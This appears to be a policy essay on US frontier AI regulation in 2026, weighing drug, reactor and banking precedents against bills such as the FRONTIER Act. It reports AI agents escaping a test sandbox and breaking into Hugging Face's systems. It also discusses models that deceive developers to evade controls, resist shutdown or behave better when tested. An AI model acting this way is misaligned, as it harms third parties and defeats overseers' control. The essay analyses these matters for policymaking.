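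The suspension resembles the seizures of 1937, when the FDA could stop a poisonous medicine only because its label said "elixir". A law written for another purpose let officials act quickly, but it did not specify in advance what evidence Anthropic had to supply, or explain to the public why the models were safe to sell two weeks later. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, doubts that such a ban achieves much. He assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, so a ban gives only a short delay, which is useful if people use the time. Frances Kelsey's delays over thalidomide worked because news of the drug's harm arrived in the meantime and no rival company was about to sell the same pill.

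### The July intrusion and the September accord

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, a research group that investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

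Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. Anthropic's failures involved three outside organisations and began in April, according to Anadolu Agency. So the first of these intrusions came before Trump signed the June order, and the public learned of it almost two months after he signed.

California's reporting rule had been in force since January, but it defines a critical incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that damages only a company's systems may not count. In August, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of American policy, said at an event LawAI held with a Washington think tank that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He wanted mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate, before the next major incident.

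In September Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Congress was about to leave for the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring companies to keep an AI "kill switch". He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything more would be impossible before the midterms and probably until the new members arrived.

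The president then signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors assessing safety, and says that it left later regulation possible. The nuclear utilities also agreed to police one another after Three Mile Island, but they knew that the NRC could shut their plants. No federal agency has that sort of power over an AI developer.

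### The election and the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

That poll is weak evidence of what voters want done about frontier models. Its question covered AI and data centres together, and WilmerHale lists the campaign's main AI issues as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". That result is more relevant, but it does not support any particular remedy.

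The quickest binding response of the autumn concerned China's access to chips and had little to do with AI safety. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties also tried to attach several existing chip bills to the annual defence bill.

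By early December there were many bills and drafts on AI safety, some with bipartisan support. The Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas would survive, whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A similar rivalry over jurisdiction, between the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, killed the drug bill of 1936.

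The president can also veto any bill that passes. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, expects these limits to favour a light law. Nat Purser, whose group supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and state laws were adding to the pressure on Congress.

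### A near miss, a controversy or neither

Some events of 2026 resemble the thalidomide case. In both cases officials held back a product, and the public then learned that companies had run their trials carelessly. Merrell had given the FDA a very incomplete list of the doctors who had its pills, and several AI developers could not contain the agents they were testing. But thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad, and photographs of them frightened Americans by showing what the country had escaped. The known harm from the AI intrusions was to organisations' computer systems, and hardly any voter had a loss to be angry about. In that respect the intrusions are closer to the Equifax breach, or to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which warned specialists of an accident that had not yet happened.

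The reactor controversy of 1971 to 1974 is a better match. It grew over several years through a series of embarrassments, and the most damaging witnesses against the AEC were its own engineers. More than 1,000 researchers at frontier AI companies have likewise signed a letter warning of enormous risk, according to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety rules, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. The AEC was also judging the safety of a technology it was trying to promote, much as AI companies now do under the accord. An outside shock, the oil embargo, gave Congress a reason to hurry, as the Nvidia scandal and electricity prices might do now.

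One important difference is that by 1974 the United States had been licensing reactors for twenty years, so Congress could improve matters by moving the licensing staff to a new agency. No federal law requires permission to release an AI model, so there is no such staff to move. Congress would have to create the power, as it did for drugs in 1938, but without a hundred deaths in the news.

The run of incidents may matter more than any one of them, which would fit DeLeo and colleagues' finding about policy windows. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist, made much the same point about AI at the conference that Bracy describes. He said that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine all count. Another panellist, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University, thought that society had very little tolerance for harm to children. An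 incident involving a chatbot and a child could therefore prompt Congress to act before another intrusion does, and a frontier safety bill might pass as part of the response, as the proof-of-effectiveness requirement did in 1962.

### How much the incidents added

Most of the main ideas before Congress predate the incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed in January that independent experts audit frontier developers, with access to confidential information. California had already enacted an incident reporting requirement, and Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Pillsbury (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law appeared in the same week as the June order, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress in November and can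 now propose it there.

The incidents have altered some of these drafts. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a frontier AI bill she had worked on with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting, adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The summer's incidents probably contributed to the expanded reporting. The election seems to explain the limited override better, because Democrats no longer have to accept a broad one to get a bill through the House, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

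The summer's events also strengthened the case for examining models earlier. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a regulator who saw only finished products would have learned of the danger too late. In August, Arnold asked for more visibility into how companies use models internally. Seven months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had proposed that audits cover internal use, so here too the escape added support for an existing proposal. Thalidomide likewise led to earlier review of drugs.

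The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a House group that members of both parties launched in November, is harder to trace to an older draft. It plans to respond quickly to an AI failure, find out what went wrong and advise Congress. It has no legal powers, but quick findings might still help, since Congress passed the Patriot Act years before an inquiry had explained the September 11 attacks.

So far the record fits the weak version of the claim, but the test is incomplete. Congress has not passed an AI oversight bill, and last-minute additions such as the 1962 consent rule appear only when a bill is about to become law.

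### Waiting for a disaster

Some people in the industry expect no serious regulation until many people have died. In February 2026 Russell said that one chief executive had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would make governments regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Russell gave Gilman a fuller version, in which the executive thought governments would otherwise stay out until something larger and irreversible happened.

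The remark is second-hand, from an unnamed speaker, and Russell has a cause to promote, but the reasoning behind it is worth taking seriously. Each company fears that if it stops, its rivals will carry on, and Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Only a government can hold all of them to that, and the executive doubts that governments will act without a shock. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also predicted such a shock in an interview with Kennedy (2026) for the Channel 4 News article *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

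When asked what an AI Chernobyl might be, Russell described an engineered disease, or a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's banks for weeks. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars in today's money, and that Covid-19 killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars. The executive's "best case" depends on the disaster being near the bottom of that range.

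The prediction is too strong, because Europe and three American states have already passed laws on frontier models, and the European law allows models to be taken off the market. Catastrophes also don't reliably lead to regulation. Congress took six years to respond to the wreck of the *Sultana*. Chernobyl itself led governments to adopt two international conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, but the NRC, which regulated reactors of a different design, concluded in 1989 that its rules needed no immediate changes. After a disaster involving one company's model, other companies might likewise argue that their models are different and need no new rules.

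### The case for acting first

The argument against waiting does not depend on predicting how Congress will behave. After every crisis in this history, the country could still hold hearings, study its mistakes and write a better law. If the first AI catastrophe could be beyond repair, nobody can count on learning from it, and even a small chance of such a catastrophe outweighs a good deal of wasted compliance work. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind, also says in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

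Russell supports the argument with a partly mistaken comparison to nuclear reactors. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that European reactors must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI engineers put the chance of catastrophe from their work at 60 or 70 per cent. He concludes that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His figures give a factor of about seven million at most, they compare a yearly risk with one that has no time limit, and the engineers are guessing. Still, an industry whose own staff guess that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, would have trouble meeting any ordinary safety standard.

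Reactor licensing is the best precedent for regulating an accident that has never happened, and it partly supports this side. Officials required protection against a meltdown long before Three Mile Island, and the containment building there worked, but they had planned mainly for a different kind of accident.

Amodei once thought this problem decisive. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which would produce the evidence for better rules. He now says Mythos has supplied that evidence and calls for binding regulation, though he still opposes rules for dangers that have not yet taken shape. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it could afford them more easily than a smaller rival. Amodei would regulate once a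 danger is visible, without waiting for a catastrophe, which puts him between the other two positions. This standard relies heavily on companies to reveal the danger, and in late July Anthropic disclosed intrusions that went back to April.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to build capacity now and put off heavier rules. Under their proposal, "radical optionality", officials would quickly acquire information, expert staff and legal powers while avoiding overregulation, because institutions take years to build and a crisis may come before they are ready. The bank holiday of 1933 is good evidence for building capacity early, because officials could not have separated sound banks from unsound ones so quickly without decades of earlier examinations.

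Another proposal on the institute's website would pass a law now but delay its duties until an AI tool could check compliance cheaply. In one example, the tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent and could cost no more than $10,000 per model. People who want rules would accept a delay, and people who fear premature rules would commit themselves to later ones. LawAI concedes that a reluctant Commerce Secretary might never declare that the tool exists. In 1991 Congress addressed that problem in banking by requiring supervisors to act when capital fell to set levels, but even those triggers failed to catch Silicon Valley Bank. The AI trigger also depends on the cost of compliance, so danger might arrive before compliance becomes cheap enough to set it off.

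### The case against haste

The simplest argument for holding back is that regulation would slow a technology that will do great good. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, take the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as representative of this view, which treats regulation as premature and a threat to innovation and to the country's lead over its rivals. They criticise both this camp and people who predict extinction for describing the future as more or less fixed, which leaves little room for ordinary, adjustable policy. The criticism fits the extremes better than it fits someone like Amodei, who wants rules for present dangers and stricter ones only if the dangers grow.

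Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor who spoke on the same panel as Russell in February, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but she wanted work on the weaknesses of AI systems to start immediately. If she is right about the next five years, there is time to write careful rules. The summer's intrusions, five months after she spoke, were not catastrophes and so do not refute her, but they suggest that companies had less control over their agents than they thought.

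Romano's complaint that legislators pass financial laws in a crisis before they understand it is a better reason for caution, but it is also a reason not to wait. If Congress puts off AI legislation until a catastrophe, it will write the law in the worst conditions, with whatever drafts are at hand. The steamboat laws illustrate the difficulty, since the hasty Act of 1838 did little good and the better one of 1852 came only after many more deaths.

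## What form AI oversight may take

If Congress writes an AI law in a hurry, it will probably work from existing drafts, of which there were many by December 2026. Their sponsors borrow from reactor licensing, drug approval and financial regulation, but few copy a whole regime, so a proposal for "an NRC for AI" may not involve licences.

### A commission like the NRC

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sketched an AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), published in September. He cites the NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as precedents. He would prefer a body close to the NRC, with five members, including a chair, and independence from the president. He thinks a group deliberates better than a single head, and that independence would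 reduce political pressure.

The commission might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of being created. It could investigate and fine companies, require regular reports from them, write rules after weighing costs and benefits, and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether it should license anything.

He therefore copies the NRC's commission structure but is unsure about licensing, its best-known power. The 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission showed that the two can be separated, but the NRC started with a licensing system it could use on its first day. An AI commission without one would rely on reports, rules and emergency orders, and Three Mile Island showed how badly a five-member commission can handle an emergency.

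Some Democrats want both a new agency and a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, proposes an independent AI safety agency and compulsory reporting of breaches. He would also ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design more capable successors. A law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna of California. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Employees who deployed "unauthorized systems" or disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. The word "unauthorized" implies that some official would authorise other systems, which is closer to reactor licensing than anything Sunstein commits himself to.

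### A ban until an agency exists

In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition's criteria include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems in July, so the ban would apply to existing models if one of these abilities is enough, though it might apply to nothing yet if a system needs all of them.

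This bill comes closer to drug approval than any other before Congress, because it keeps a product off the market until the government acts. It lacks the other half of Carpenter's definition, which is required experiments that give officials a basis for approval. Requiring them would presumably be left to the new agency. Unlike the 60-day drug rule, the bill would also make delay hurt the companies, because the pause would continue while Congress was deadlocked. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for an agency.

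The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s did so voluntarily, but AI companies have products on sale and would fight a compulsory pause.

OpenAI has moved away from supporting government approval of models. It advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its blueprint of June 2026 would instead require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan resembles the 1938 drug rule but gives the regulator no power to object, so a CAISI official could not hold up a model as Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide.

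### Where drug approval fits frontier AI badly

Approval works for medicines partly because of features of the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe those features and ask how many hold for frontier AI. They say the answers could change if policy or the industry changes, so they don't claim to show that approval is impossible.

A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but developers and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either step can change how dangerous it is. Officials would have to decide which changes create a new product. They would also have trouble pooling evidence. Thousands of patients take the same drug, but a fault in one modified version of a model may not exist in the others.

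An abandoned drug poses little danger in the laboratory. An unreleased AI model can be stolen, and the July intrusion showed that one can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need permission for large training runs or the data centres that run them. The danger before release is a stronger argument against relying on a single check before sale than against the modern drug system, in which official review starts before the first human test. A data-centre permit would be closer to a reactor licence than a drug approval.

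The most serious difficulty is measuring the risk. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they have tests and statistics for it. Nobody has a comparable set of known harms and tests for frontier AI. People can sometimes name the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Testers may also miss some harms entirely, because they mostly check for problems they have already thought of, just as bank stress tests run before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

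Reactor licensing has the same problem. Regulators dealt with this by assuming the worst in their calculations, but they still overlooked the kind of small leak that occurred at Three Mile Island. The FDA didn't start with good tests either, and had no lasting definition of a sound study until 1970. Regulators can require approval before the science is ready, but approvals mean less until the science improves.

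Regulators also need to see what companies are doing. Banks give their supervisors hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter, while AI developers disclose inconsistently and have reasons to withhold information. Even the FDA does not get everything it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 that found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

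Enforcement could fail if many small or foreign laboratories learned to build powerful models. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, which makes them easier to watch than drug companies, at least until cheaper models catch up. Regulating the companies therefore looks feasible enough now, but the tests are much less ready.

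### The reactor complaint applied to AI

Opponents of AI licensing expect it to add cost and delay, as they believe the NRC did to reactors. Their concern is partly fair, because a review as long as the one for Vogtle would make no sense for AI models, which companies often replace within a year.

The complaint is weaker as an account of history, because utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. The comparison with reactors also exaggerates the burden on AI companies. Every reactor needs its own licence, but one review of a model could cover all its customers unless officials decided to license each data centre.

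David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, made a similar complaint about AI in July. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones. According to the journalists Eastland and Cook, Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. But no approval regime existed. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the president's June order cut the government's early access to a model to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts. The suspension of Anthropic's models was too short to explain Kimi K3, which must have been in development for months. Sacks may still be right that a slow regulator would help Chinese companies later.

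### A self-regulator under the SEC

Treasury officials preferred an approach from finance that leaves more work to industry. In July Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that regulates them under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would vet the safety of models and report to the SEC. The president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

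The plan's backers were trying to satisfy AI companies and Wall Street firms. Anthropic had objected to the June suspension, and OpenAI had objected to the changes the government sought before OpenAI released its Sol model. Both companies wanted more predictable treatment, while Wall Street firms wanted less risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The plan would give both industries a larger part in setting safety standards.

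Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar proposal the same week. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and industry would pay for the board's staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the proposal. Industry money is an advantage because a government office would struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

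The banking record suggests that self-regulation works when firms must cover one another's losses, as Indiana's banks did. AI companies do not pay for each other's accidents. Makers of openly available models might also stay outside a self-regulatory body for AI, as the trust companies were outside the New York Clearinghouse in 1907.

The NRC's authority backed the utilities' institute, but the SEC has no power over AI models, and its expertise is in securities. When the Treasury plan became public, nobody had settled which tests the AI body would run, how it would pay for them or what the SEC would do. The first thing to settle is whether the body could keep a model off the market.

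### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bills combine the models. On 4 June, two days after the president's order, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan said it was meant to address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, wanted to avoid fifty sets of state rules.

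DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft's frontier rules borrow heavily from California, New York and Illinois, and that only Illinois required outside audits. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

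A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills to match the committees' jurisdictions. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

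- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model's capabilities, uses and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year.
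- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. Its experts assess continuously whether the company has brought catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, in specified ways such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the Act, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Drug reviewers make a similar judgement, but since 1962 they have had controlled trials to show the benefit. The Act's verifiers would have company reports on capabilities and intended uses, which are much weaker evidence of benefit.

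If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and the company can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation.

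These powers would also limit the government, because no federal official could use any other law to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department, which met no such standard when it suspended Anthropic's models in June, would have to name the danger and state what the company must do to get a restriction lifted.

| Proposal | What officials would review | When | Who would decide | What the decider could stop or order |
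|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Companies, through reports and investigations | Continuously | Five commissioners | Fines and emergency orders, perhaps licences |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI systems | Before further development | Congress, by creating an agency | All of it, until the agency exists |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Each frontier model | Before release | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Nothing |
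| Treasury plan | Models, by methods still to be settled | Not settled | An industry-backed body under the SEC | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's safety framework and risks | Yearly audits, and continuous assessment of the largest companies | Private verifiers, and the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Temporary suspension of a model |

Apart from the Sanders-Casar bill, none of these clearly requires government approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act is closest to bank supervision, with an emergency power to stop a release like the one Congress added for drugs in 1962. That may be why it has a chance of passing. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo of California told a September conference that both the big developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

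One of the main disputes is over the role of private verifiers. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers them to technical standards fixed in law because methods will change as models do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checks first, because no private market for them exists yet, and hand them over gradually, if at all.

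The steamboat law of 1838 supports the second view, since Congress required inspections when few competent inspectors were available. Banks that disliked their supervisor could often switch to another, and the FRONTIER Act could create a similar problem by having developers hire their own verifiers. The sponsors evidently saw this risk, because the bill would have the GAO report every year on how independent the verifiers are. A simpler remedy would be for the government to assign each company a verifier and charge the company for the work.

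Preemption, the override of state law, has caused the most opposition. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. The July bill would still stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of her revision, which has a narrower override, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

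Critics also object that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an employee could still report an incident confidentially but would have no protection against losing their job afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar objection. The omission looks serious because insiders gave some of the most important warnings about nuclear reactors.

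Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a different outline in July. His SAFE AI Act would set up a process to test and verify models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. It would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Who would inherit the work

Congress has usually given new powers to an agency that already existed, and CAISI is the obvious candidate for AI. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025. It has never had a statute of its own, so an administration could close it. The June draft would have given it one and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the director, and the centre's standards would have been voluntary, according to the Office of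 Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

The July bill does not mention the centre. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill would give nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, without the money or special hiring powers in the June draft. The post is also pessimistic about the centre, because the centre has recently lost senior people, but argues that a new office in the same department is unlikely to do better.

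Committee boundaries may explain the change. In June the House Science Committee (2026) had its own text creating a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in Commerce, while the FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If both became law, Commerce could end up with two AI offices, a small case of layering.

An AI regulator built from either office would start with much less than the NRC, which inherited a large staff and rules already in force. CAISI's experience of testing models would be of some use, as the Comptroller's files were in March 1933. But CAISI tests models by agreement and has never had to refuse anyone.

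The Commerce Department also exists largely to help American business, so placing an AI regulator there would recreate the dual mandate that Congress ended for reactors in 1974. Even so, draft bills have put AI oversight in Commerce since before the recent incidents. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), for instance, proposed an AI Safety Review Office there. The main alternative is the Energy Department, which Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri chose for an evaluation programme in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Energy has national laboratories and long experience handling secrets, but it also promotes nuclear power.

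### Clauses that answer the incidents of 2026

The FRONTIER Act came out within three days of OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible for the July intrusion, too soon for anyone to have designed the bill around the event. Its sponsors still presented it as a response. A statement in a July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office said that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week".

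Its clause on deception, for example, would require a company to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 had almost the same clause in 2025, before the 2026 events to which this one seems to respond. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had also proposed in June that companies report models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, companies would have seven days to report, and Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases within 48 hours.

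The rule on near misses would change more. The federal bill's summary lists loss of control without California's requirement that it cause death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. New York had already chosen 72 hours, so the shorter deadline may also owe little to the intrusion.

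Reports would help only if somebody analysed them, which the NRC failed to do with the warning from Davis-Besse. The new Under Secretary would receive the AI reports, which is one more reason to worry that the bill gives the office no budget of its own.

The clearest response to the Hugging Face intrusion came a month later. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add containment requirements. If such a clause becomes law, it will be a late addition, much like the 1962 patient consent rule.

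Other bills concern the same kind of harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them, and Trahan has a House bill with the same aim. Representative Ted Lieu of California would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. The liability bills are the easiest to enact without a new regulator, since courts would enforce them. But victims could sue only after they had been harmed, and a company may not be able to pay for a very large disaster.

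### What the Supreme Court may have closed off

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress relied on that ruling when it gave similar protection to later commissions, including the NRC. But in 2020 the Court ruled that Congress could not give such protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two labour boards out of office while they sued him. The Court added that the Federal Reserve was different because it followed the tradition of the country's first two national banks.

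Sunstein wrote in September 2026 that the Supreme Court had consigned independent agencies to "the constitutional garbage heap", except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably could not create an independent AI commission, though he does not rule it out. An AI agency is unlikely to qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception, which rests on the tradition of the early national banks.

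Congress could still set up a five-member commission, but the president could probably dismiss any member at will. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise not to, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 shows how little protection such a promise might give. The proposals from El-Sayed and others for an "independent" agency have the same problem if "independent" means independent of the White House.

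Independence for an AI regulator could mean independence from the industry and from officials who promote it. The 1974 separation of nuclear regulation from promotion was meant to secure this kind of independence, and the Supreme Court's rulings don't prevent it. The Kemeny commission thought it mattered more than independence from the president.

The rulings on dismissal don't apply to a body like FINRA, because its managers are private employees. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator would probably need a government body to confirm its most serious orders, and the Treasury plan had not yet specified how far the SEC's role would extend.

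The FRONTIER Act has no such problem, because the Under Secretary answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. This puts the emergency power entirely under political control. A company can challenge an order in court, but the bill's summary describes no way for anyone to challenge a refusal to issue one. The bill has no equivalent of the 1991 capital triggers that force bank supervisors to act. Its closest provision is a 72-hour referral, after which the Secretary may still do nothing.
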